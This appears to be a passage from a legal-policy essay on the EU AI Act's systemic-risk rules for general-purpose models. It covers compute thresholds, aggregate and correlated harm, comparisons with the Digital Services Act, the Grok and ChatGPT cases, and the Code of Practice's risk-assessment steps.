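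The Commission expects the level of high-impact capabilities to change over time. This approach is defensible if the aim is to concentrate on new and poorly understood models. It also means the authorities do not have to define what level of skill in chemistry, for example, is dangerous.

The procedure reduces the problem for models already in the class. A provider argues against the presumption when it notifies the Commission, which judges whether the model is among the most advanced at that time. Reassessment under Article 52(5) is for models that the Commission has designated. The Guidelines describe no equivalent for a model that came in through the compute presumption and has since fallen behind, so being overtaken does not clearly release its provider from the duty.

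The objection is stronger for the risks. Suppose only a few models can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack today, and dozens of cheap ones can in two years. The danger to the Union will have grown, but on the level reading the newest models may no longer add much to it, and their providers could argue that the risk has stopped being systemic.

Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk as serious harm that can spread, whichever model causes it, and state in a separate provision which providers have to deal with it. They accept limiting the duty to large companies or the most capable models, to spare small firms or to focus enforcement. But they object to a definition that implies other models cannot cause systemic harm, and point to the "nudification" of photographs with image models far behind the frontier. Their proposal seems right and would make the law easier to read,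 but it would require an amendment.

### Five to 15 providers or hundreds of models

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that five to 15 providers would be subject to its Safety and Security chapter. Forecasts of the number of models are much higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, also projects a large number, and warns that its count is probably too low because developers are less likely to document models far behind the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

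These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because one provider can have many models. The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a forecast that counts releases separately will exceed the number of models in the legal sense. Even so, overseeing a hundred models would be a very different task for the AI Office from the one the drafters had in mind, and some of the new providers would be smaller companies without a large safety team.

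The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. The Commission can set one by delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without reopening the whole law, and Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52(2) already contains one.

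The Commission has been slow to revise the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a press report on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a change. As of early December 2026, no revision has appeared, and the threshold is still 10^25.

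### Compute as a measure of capability

Raising the threshold would not settle whether compute is the right measure. Hacker and colleagues note that better training methods, especially reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and more efficient use of compute have undermined compute as a measure. They add that it does not indicate where a model is used. A small model built into critical infrastructure can fall below the threshold, while a huge one that hardly anybody uses exceeds it.

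*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many capability tests on one scale to compare models from different years. It estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, two years after a model is trained with 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with about 3 × 10^23, far below the threshold.

A higher threshold would make it even easier to stay outside the presumption. Suppose the Commission raised it tenfold, to 10^26 operations, to reduce the number of models covered. At the same rate of progress, after about 15 months a developer could use 10^25 operations, a tenth of the new limit, to match a model trained with 10^26.

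Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, it should fall, because models can reach that level with less and less compute. If it is meant to catch only the most advanced models, it may have to rise as more companies can afford large training runs. Article 3(64) suggests the second purpose because it compares models with the most advanced ones, but many of the dangers in recital 110 suggest the first.

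The counting rules leave another gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The Commission does not require the developer to count the compute used to train the large model. A developer could spend 5 × 10^25 operations on a model it never releases, then use 4 × 10^24 to distil it into a product. The product might be nearly as capable, but the presumption would not apply to it.

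Defenders reply that critics expect too much of compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to identify models that warrant notification and closer study. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards a model needs, and regulators would update the threshold and supplement it with other measures. Compute has an advantage as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test.

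The Act mostly follows that design, with its early notification, rebuttal and designation procedure, but the other measures are missing. The legislators expected the Commission to supplement the threshold with benchmarks and indicators of capability, and the threshold works badly as a first filter without them. According to LexisNexis, however, the Commission put the criteria for systemic risk among the items it had "de-prioritised" for 2026.

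### A biology model that seems to escape

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ESM3's provider has to assess the risk that somebody will use it to make a biological weapon.

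The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. These ratings are subjective and not based on laboratory tests, and the paper acknowledges that other researchers doubt whether today's biological tools add much to real-world risk. Its legal argument requires only that such added risk be possible, because recital 110 lists lower barriers to weapons development as an example of systemic risk.

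ESM3 appears to fall outside Chapter V, which covers only general-purpose models, however dangerous a model is. Under the Guidelines, a general-purpose model normally generates human language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 produces proteins. The Commission also gives models built specifically for physical systems as an example of models that are out of scope.

Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Act itself is more open to counting biology models as general-purpose. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained at scale on large amounts of data, and even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input and output, which would be odd if no biology model could qualify. The Guidelines also allow a model that misses the usual criterion to qualify if it is "exceptionally"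 general.

The paper gives a compute figure of 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, the only one that can be downloaded, but this needs correcting. By the Commission's formula, a model of that size would have to go through the reported 771 billion training tokens about 165 times to use that much compute. The figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through an API with safety filters. If so, the downloadable version may fall below even the 10^23 mark for general-purpose models, and the case for including it is weaker than the paper suggests.

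Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b) and revise the Guidelines so that a model can be general within one field, such as protein biology. This would be quick, but by the same reasoning, a weather model that performs many different forecasting tasks might also count as general. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would take longer, but it would address the actual problem, which is that a specialised model can be dangerous without being general in any ordinary sense.

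## Harm across a whole population: aggregate, correlated and cascading

A provider whose model falls under Article 55 must assess "systemic risks at Union level". The phrase could mean that the provider has to add up its model's effects on the Union's whole population. It could also mean much less, for instance that a dangerous model is a matter for the whole Union rather than one member state.

### Three kinds of harm

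Harm can be *aggregate*, meaning that many small harms add up to a serious one. Wrongly denying one applicant an interview is unfair but minor. If a hiring product does this to 100,000 applicants, a whole group may find it harder to get work.

Harm is *correlated* when the same failure occurs in many places at once. Suppose the Californian company updates its model overnight, and the new version misreads CVs written in Portuguese. By morning, every hiring product built on the model may have the same fault.

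Correlation between decisions matters even when the total harm stays the same. Suppose an applicant sends one CV to ten employers, each of which shortlists 15% of applicants. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.85^10, or about 20%. If they all use the same model and it always gives the same CV the same result, the chance is 85%. Applicants get 1.5 interviews on average in both cases, but in the second case most get none and the rest get ten.

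Harm *cascades* when one failure sets off others. If a grid operator relies on a model that badly underestimates the next day's electricity demand, trains may stop and hospitals may cancel operations, even though neither the railway nor the hospitals use the model.

Article 3(65) does not name aggregate, correlated or cascading harm, but it fits the first two fairly well. A risk can be systemic because of the models' reach, and reach matters largely because harms add up across users. A flaw that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain" will turn up in many products, so one model can cause correlated failures. Cascades have less support in the text, because a power cut, for example, does not spread along the AI value chain, and only recital 110 mentions a "chain reaction". A cascade should still qualify if it starts with a flaw that other products could inherit and seriously damages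 health or safety.

The Act is weakest on correlated failures in models from different companies. Article 55 does not expressly require any provider to look for them, so any monitoring would fall to the AI Office.

### An invented hiring example

In this invented example, 2,000 employers use a screening product built on a general-purpose model. Each employer receives 100 applications from people who have taken a career break. The model shortlists only 15% of them, while 20% of comparable applicants without a break make the shortlist.

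For *n* applications, chance alone produces a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread around the average) of √(*n* × 0.2 × 0.8).

| Who looks at the results | Applications | Expected on shortlist | Actual | Standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 100 | 20 | 15 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Three employers together | 300 | 60 | 45 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
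| All 2,000 employers | 200,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 179 | 56 |

An employer with 15 people on its shortlist has no reason to suspect the model, because even with a fair product, about one employer in eight would see 15 or fewer by chance. But chance cannot explain a shortfall of 10,000 across all the employers.

The calculation treats the applications as independent, which may understate the standard deviation. If they came from 20,000 people who each applied to ten employers and got the same result every time, the standard deviation would be about 566, and the shortfall would still be nearly 18 times that.

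Finding the bias doesn't require data from the whole Union. Three employers who compared results would have grounds to suspect it. The Californian company could find it without any employers by running 10,000 test CVs through the model, though it would have to use instructions like those in the software firm's product. It would expect 2,000 CVs on the shortlist, with a standard deviation of 40, and see 1,500. The test would reveal only the shortlisting rate. The 10,000 lost places also depend on how many employers use the product and how many people apply.

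A provider with a duty about its model could therefore stop after finding and reporting a gap of five percentage points, whereas a duty about the population would also require it to estimate how many people the gap affects.

The total number of interviews may not fall in this example, because other applicants may get the 10,000 missing places. The harm lies mainly in who gets them, so the broad reading of "Union market", which counts damage to rights as a market impact, fits this example better than the narrow one.

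### The case for a population duty

The argument that Article 55 requires the larger estimate has four premises:

1. The risks are "at Union level", so a provider has to look beyond individual customers and individual member states.
2. A risk can have a significant market impact because of the models' reach. Reach depends on how many people use a model, and two identical models can differ in it.
3. The risk must be one that can spread at scale along the value chain. A provider that examined one product at a time could not tell whether this condition was met.
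4. Under recital 110, systemic risks grow with reach as well as with capabilities.

If all four hold, a provider has to ask what its model's flaws and capabilities add up to across the Union.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because "at Union level" might describe who deals with the risk. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The fourth premise rests on a recital, which cannot add to the articles. The second and third rest on the definition itself and provide most of the argument's support. Even so, harmful effects can make a risk systemic without the model having wide reach, so a provider worried about a single chemical attack does not have to count users.

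Taken literally, the argument may also make a provider's duty too broad. The definition refers to "models" in the plural, so a provider might have to consider the combined reach of every advanced model, including those of its competitors. No company could do this properly, because it cannot see its competitors' customers.

### The case for a duty about one model

The opposing argument starts from the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities". A capability belongs to a model regardless of who uses it, and a developer can test for it before having any customers. Carey adds that the classification is binary, with a model either posing systemic risk or not. Harm to a population comes in degrees, so one might expect a law built around it to set several levels of duty.

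Article 55 also binds each provider separately. Suppose five companies each supply the model behind a fifth of the 2,000 employers' hiring products, and all five models have the same bias. Each company then accounts for 2,000 of the 10,000 lost places. If each assesses only its own model, nobody has to work out the total.

The legislators wrote a population test elsewhere in the Act. Article 3(61) defines a "widespread infringement" partly by harm to the "collective interests of individuals" in at least two member states other than the one where the breach took place or the company responsible is based. A second version covers the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once, which comes close to a definition of correlated harm. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) has no such test. This is not very strong evidence that the legislators did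 not want one there, because a systemic risk, unlike a widespread infringement, need not involve a breach of the law.

According to Hacker and colleagues, both Keller and colleagues and Kutterer suggest that the Act's concepts of risk mostly concern individual actors or groups of actors, not the system as a whole.

The two arguments can be reconciled because they rely on different parts of the definition. "Specific to the high-impact capabilities" limits where a risk may come from, while "significant impact" concerns how large its effects are. On the most convincing reading, a model provider has to consider effects across the Union, but only those that come through its own models, and only if advanced capabilities make the risk significantly greater.

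That last condition could still exclude the hiring example. The studies that Hacker and colleagues review found mixed results on whether bias grows with model size. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. Their conclusion depends on counting wider use as part of the level of risk.

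### Systemic risk in financial law

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it has a narrower meaning. The 2010 regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, defined it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea to research on the bank runs of the 1930s, in which failing local banks brought down others.

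Financial systemic risk is therefore mainly about cascades and correlation. Kaufman and Scott, whom Carey quotes, define it as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts, and treat correlation among most or all of the parts as evidence of that risk. Aggregate harm alone is not systemic in this sense. If a bank overcharges ten million customers by one euro each, they lose ten million euros in total, but the financial system still works as before.

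Unlike financial law, the AI Act does not require a system to break down for a risk to count as systemic, so a large enough number of unfair rejections could qualify. But the Act is stricter about the source of the risk, which must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Because even a small bank can start a panic, financial law does not require systemic risk to be specific to the most sophisticated banks.

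Carey attributes part of the difference to the source of the danger. In finance, failures spread through dependencies inside the system, such as loans between banks. Many of the risks of general-purpose AI come from the way a model interacts with the society around it, for example by reinforcing inequality. Such risks are more diffuse than a bank run and harder to quantify. The Act sensibly did not copy the financial definition, which would have missed most of them. But finance also has an institution whose task is to look at the whole system, while Article 55 starts with what each provider can find out about its own models.

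### Systemic risk on large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, comes closer to a duty about a population. Under Article 33, the strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population. Article 34 requires these services to assess four categories of systemic risk:

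- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

Article 35 then requires them to reduce the risks they find. The DSA does not define systemic risk, and its list is not exhaustive.

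The European Commission has applied these rules to aggregate harm. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that had produced billions of impressions in the Union. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not properly assess the probability and severity of the risk, the same two elements that define "risk" in Article 3(2) of the AI Act. Meta can still reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

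Harm can also accumulate in one person. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes preliminary findings from November 2026 on TikTok's recommendations. A single video about sadness or body image may do little damage, but the Commission is concerned that TikTok repeatedly recommends similar videos to the same user and did not adequately assess their possible cumulative effect.

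The DSA has a procedure for examining systemic risks across companies. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, published its first annual report on recurring systemic risks in November 2025, in cooperation with the Commission.

A duty to consider the whole population is easier to justify for a platform than for a model provider, because the platform is better able to observe that population. Meta runs the service on which the advertisements appear and can count them. The Californian company does not run the 2,000 employers' hiring process and may not know that the employers exist.

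### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues propose a framework that would cover both laws. It sorts systemic risks into four levels by what must combine to cause the harm. The examples in the table are adapted from theirs, and the last column applies Article 55 to each.

| Level | Example | Position under Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Products for hiring, lending and content moderation inherit one model's bias | Covered if the risk is significantly greater in advanced models |
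| Several models | Models trained on similar data lead many traders to sell at the same time | Each provider assesses its own model, with no express duty to assess the combination |
| Model and platform | A chatbot makes abusive images and a social network spreads them | Recital 118 points to the DSA |
| Model and institution | Police send patrols where a model trained on biased records directs them | A model provider may have to assess the risk, but Article 55 does not bind the police |

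The four levels do not correspond exactly to the three kinds of harm. The single-model level includes both aggregate and correlated harm, and a cascade could start at any level. The levels are mainly useful for showing how much the harm depends on connections between models and their surroundings, which a provider cannot observe by testing a model in isolation.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act. A platform with an old design stays within the DSA as long as it has enough users, so the DSA largely avoids the moving target problem. The DSA also has no market condition.

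Hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make, illustrate the difference between the AI Act and the DSA. Chelli and colleagues, whom Hacker and colleagues cite, measured a hallucination rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now long out of date. If newer models make fewer mistakes, it is hard to call the risk specific to advanced capabilities. A provider might still have to assess it under the AI Act if better models state their errors more convincingly and people act on them more often, but Hacker and colleagues consider this a "narrow road". Under the DSA, a search engine that gives millions of people false information about an election has to assess that risk even if its model is more accurate than earlier ones.

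The AI Act's approach is still defensible. User numbers are a good guide to the spread of scams or propaganda but a poor guide to the danger of a biological weapon. A duty on model providers also applies before a model reaches a platform, so it can prevent some harms at the source. The DSA, in addition, covers only certain online services. The hiring product in the invented example is neither a platform nor a search engine, so the DSA would impose no duty on anyone in that chain, however many applicants the model marked down.

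An open list also has problems. Critics surveyed by Hacker and colleagues object that the DSA has no core definition of systemic risk, which leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms. They also ask which part of a service the platform has to assess. The DSA has the better concept for harm across a population, but it applies it to too few of the companies that build on AI models.

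### Recital 118 and Grok

When a very large platform builds a general-purpose model into its service, both the AI Act and the DSA may apply. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplication: because the platform already has to manage its risks under the DSA, authorities should presume that the corresponding duties in the AI Act are fulfilled. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

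This presumption has a weak legal basis. Article 55 contains no exception for models on platforms, and a recital cannot create one. The only presumption of conformity in Article 55 is for harmonised standards.

It also assumes that the platform's risk assessment deals with the model. Hacker and colleagues think the presumption can work only if the assessment covers how the model changes the platform's existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and what new risks arise from combining them. Microsoft would have to test whether the model in its Bing search engine was safe and also consider how the model's answers affect the way people find information.

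In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, could ask Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. LexisNexis (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days. The harm was aggregate, although each image could also seriously harm the person in it. It was also correlated, because the same safeguard was missing for everyone who used the feature.

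If recital 118 worked as intended, X should have identified the risk from Grok in advance. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a "related system" under the DSA.

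The European Commission announced a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok, and whether X sent a separate risk report before the deployment. The DSA requires such a report for features with a critical impact on a platform's risks. According to PPC Land, the provisions at stake are Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2).

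The case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle wrote about it. Cook and Chan (2026) explain in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the €120 million fine X is contesting in court came from a separate two-year investigation. The Commission imposed that fine in late 2025, partly because X's blue checkmarks could mislead users.

The AI Act would have been of little help at the time, because the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Even with its present powers, the Office would have faced the problem that image models far behind the frontier can also digitally undress people. On the level reading, the images may not have been a systemic risk under the Act unless the comparison included Grok's integration into X.

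So under recital 118, the authorities would have looked to an assessment that X had not made, rather than to a duty that may not have covered the images. The exception would not have helped much either, because it applies to risks the DSA does not cover, and the DSA plainly covers illegal images. The problem was that X left the model out of its assessment, which the recital does not address.

The EU has since banned AI "nudification" tools, and the ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. The ban targets a use, so enforcing it does not require showing that the underlying model is among the most advanced. Vergnolle questions whether a new prohibition was the best response when the Commission could have enforced the existing rules more vigorously.

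### ChatGPT as a search engine

Recital 118 may soon matter for a much more widely used chatbot. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated under the DSA, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing systemic risks.

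It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that its search function has 159.1 million users in the Union, but that these are only part of its user base. Many conversations involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system that OpenAI has to assess. If it is not one, the DSA might cover a request for medical advice only when ChatGPT searches the web, and not when the model answers from memory.

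The designation should at least make effects on the population easier to study, because approved researchers can request data from OpenAI for work on systemic risks. Testing Google's model alone, for example, could not show whether its AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using the same right to request data to investigate that question.

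The presumption in recital 118 should apply to OpenAI's duties under the AI Act only for the designated service. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies, which build them into products unrelated to search. A DSA assessment of ChatGPT would not show how a hiring tool built on one of those models affects applicants, so OpenAI would still have to assess that risk under Article 55.

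## The duty to assess and mitigate, step by step

Article 55(1), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, such as OpenAI. Point (a) requires the provider to evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to document its adversarial testing. Point (b) requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Point (c) covers serious incidents, and point (d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

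Point (b) is broader than points (a) and (d). A provider could do most of what (a) and (d) require without knowing who its customers are, because it can test the model on its own computers and guard the weights.

### What point (b) covers

Point (b) applies to "possible" risks that "may stem" from a model. The Act sets no minimum probability, so a provider cannot wait until harm is likely. The definition of systemic risk narrows this duty by counting harmful effects only if they are actual or "reasonably foreseeable". Without that limit, the word "possible" could cover almost any harm.

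The provider must assess the risks "including their sources". The Code of Practice lists a model's skill at finding weaknesses in software as one source of cyberattacks. It also lists the number of people who want to misuse that skill, which no test of the model can measure.

The risks may come from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Someone could steal the weights during development. Offering the weights for download creates a different risk, because the provider cannot get them back. Use is the broadest of the three. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with Article 55, defines it as use "by the Signatory or other actors". When the Spanish supermarket chain ranks applicants with a product built on the Californian model, it is using the model in this sense, although it has no contract with the provider.

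### Effort or result

Many European legal systems distinguish a duty to achieve a result, such as a courier's duty to deliver a parcel, from a duty to make a proper effort, such as a doctor's duty to treat a patient with care. Point (b) looks mostly like a duty of effort, because mitigating a risk means reducing it and the article does not specify by how much. For high-risk systems, by contrast, Article 9 requires measures that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

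A provider that assesses its model competently and takes sensible precautions has probably complied with point (b), even if a disaster follows. Skipping the assessment is a breach whether or not anything goes wrong. Results still matter to some extent, because a precaution with no effect does not mitigate anything.

The Code goes further by committing signatories to a result. They may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are "acceptable", but each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptability. Companies must set these criteria beforehand, which CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees as some protection against relaxing them as a launch approaches. The protection is weaker than CSET suggests, because a signatory may revise its criteria, provided it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days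 of approving it.

The Code makes point (d) more concrete. Each signatory sets a security goal that covers at least insiders and a team of roughly ten experienced professionals from outside who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. A model is exempt if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download, and the commitment ends when the provider publishes the weights. Neither rule depends on how many people use the model.

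### Finding the risks

Before assessing a model, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will judge its models. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then does a full assessment before release, and another if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold.

Between full assessments, the signatory runs lighter tests at points it chooses. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests running them whenever effective compute doubles, among other occasions.

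Suppose the Californian company is about to release a new model and has to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The Code describes this risk as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", for example with deception or personalised messages.

The company first compiles a list of candidate risks. The Code sorts these into five types, which match the interests named in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, harm to animals and concentration of power. Manipulation could affect both fundamental rights and society, for instance by distorting an election. When compiling the list, the company must consider what it has learned from similar models and past incidents, and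 any relevant information from the AI Office.

The provider then checks each candidate risk for three "essential characteristics", the conditions in Article 3(65): the link to high-impact capabilities, the market impact and the spread along the value chain. The Code applies the last condition to every systemic risk. It does not explain "specific to" or "Union market", so providers must choose among the competing readings themselves.

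Six "contributing characteristics" also inform the decision. Harmful manipulation could have all of them:

| Contributing characteristic | How it could apply to manipulation |
|---|---|
| Increases with capability | A better model argues more persuasively |
| Increases with reach | More users means more people to influence |
| Can materialise quickly | A campaign could run in the last days before a vote |
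| Can trigger other risks or chain reactions | Distrust of one result could spread to later elections |
| Is hard to reverse | A country cannot easily repeat an election |
| Lets a few actors cause disproportionate harm | A small group could hold thousands of conversations at once |

The Code does not specify how many of the six a risk needs. The company must assess manipulation regardless, because it is one of the four specified systemic risks, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, and cyber offence. For any other risk, this step determines whether the company has to analyse it further.

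This is the first step at which the provider considers how many people use the model. The Code's list of risk sources includes the number of business users and end-users, counting people who use the model through another company's product. A recital adds that providers should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. If the Californian company has 20 million users in the Union and expects 60 million within a year, it should therefore consider the larger number. The recital has little legal force because it is part of a voluntary code, and recitals are weaker than the code's commitments. The Code also has no method for turning user numbers into an estimate of harm.

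The company then writes scenarios for each risk it has identified. In one, a political group buys access to the model through several front companies. The group builds a chatbot to befriend undecided voters in one member state and gradually push them towards its candidate.

### Measuring the risk

The analysis draws partly on information that is not tied to a particular model. The Code's examples include literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, interviews with experts, and surveys or community consultations on how models affect people. A survey could show how many voters ask chatbots for political advice and which groups trust the answers most. But the list is only illustrative, and the research need only have the breadth and depth "appropriate for the systemic risk", so a company could rely on published studies without surveying voters itself.

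The company also has to evaluate the model itself, using state-of-the-art methods and some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous capabilities as the people likely to misuse them would. Independent outside evaluators normally have to run tests too. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a method that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed to test for manipulation. Its researchers ran nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They recorded each participant's initial attitude and randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first had no AI involvement, the second interacted with a model that was not explicitly instructed to manipulate,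 and the third interacted with a model that was. The researchers then measured changes in attitude and behaviour, for example in simulated investment decisions or choices between dietary supplements.

They measured how often the models changed people's minds and how often they tried manipulative tactics. The models used these tactics most when explicitly told to. The models were least effective on health topics, and success in one field did not predict success in another, so a provider could not use results on investments to judge the risk to an election. King also cautions that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. None of the three countries is in the EU, which adds to the uncertainty about effects there.

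A study like this can estimate the effect of one conversation, but the harm to an election also depends on the number of conversations. Suppose the Californian company finds that its model changes the voting intention of 2 in 100 people who would otherwise have kept theirs. If the effect carries over to real voters, a campaign of 50,000 conversations changes 1,000 votes, and one of five million changes 100,000. In an election decided by 30,000 votes, only the larger campaign is likely to affect the result, although the model's capability is the same in both.

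The Code's next steps allow this calculation. In risk modelling, the company sets out how a scenario could lead to harm, and it then estimates the probability and severity of that harm. It might estimate a 50% chance that a group attempts such a campaign, a 40% chance that the group gets past the safeguards, a 10% chance that it then reaches millions of voters, and a 25% chance that the election is close enough to tip. If each figure assumes that the earlier events have happened, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.5%.

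Testing the model mainly helps to estimate the second figure. The others depend on politics, the campaign's access to voters and how many people talk to chatbots, so an error in any of them could make the overall estimate wrong even if the laboratory result is very precise. The company does not have to use numbers, because the Code also accepts qualitative estimates, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. These may be more honest when the figures are guesses, but they would make a threefold increase in users easy to overlook.

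### Deciding whether to release the model

To judge whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares its findings with tiers it has defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. In an example from METR's template, a model reaches the cyberattack tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For manipulation, a company might set a tier at twice the persuasiveness of a skilled human campaigner.

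Of the method's steps, this one comes closest to a duty about what one model can do, because the Code requires companies to define tiers by capability. Tiers "may additionally" include tendencies, risk estimates or other measures, so a company could include user numbers but does not have to. If it leaves them out, the model's tier would be the same with ten thousand users as with a hundred million.

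For risks outside the specified four, a company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, it could decide that biased hiring becomes unacceptable above a certain number of wrongly rejected applicants. It cannot do this for manipulation, which is one of the four, even though the Code's description of that risk mentions "large populations".

The company must also leave a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the tests, safeguards that people might get around, and changes in the sources of the risk. The Code's only example of such a change is an improvement in capabilities after the assessment. But the Code also lists user numbers as a source, so there is a good case that the margin should allow for growth in use.

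If the company finds the risk acceptable, it may proceed. If not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Some safeguards change the model, for example by training it to refuse requests for manipulative messages. Others leave the model unchanged and reduce the risk to the population by limiting its reach. The Code suggests opening access gradually, and the company could also cap how many conversations a new customer can run.

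The Code also waives outside evaluation and the published summary of the assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also present no materially different risk scenario and have no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

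A new model that scores the same but has ten times as many users might pass all these tests. It should still not qualify for the exception, because the provider must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased. But the provider would have to look beyond the benchmarks to find such grounds. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an assessment by a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, criticises the exception because similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them, how and where.

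ALLAI has a more basic objection to the procedure: it considers every systemic risk unacceptable and doesn't think commercial companies should decide otherwise. The first claim goes too far. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks, not eliminate them, and if risk is a combination of probability and severity, the only way to eliminate it may be to release nothing. The second claim is harder to answer, because the company that defines the tiers also profits from the release, while most of the people who bear the risk have no say. At a minimum, ALLAI wants each provider to demonstrate the public benefit that justifies the risk.

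### Fundamental rights and the four specified risks

A signatory must always analyse the four specified risks. When it compiles its list of risks, it considers five types, including risks to fundamental rights, but the four specified risks cover fundamental rights only as part of harmful manipulation.

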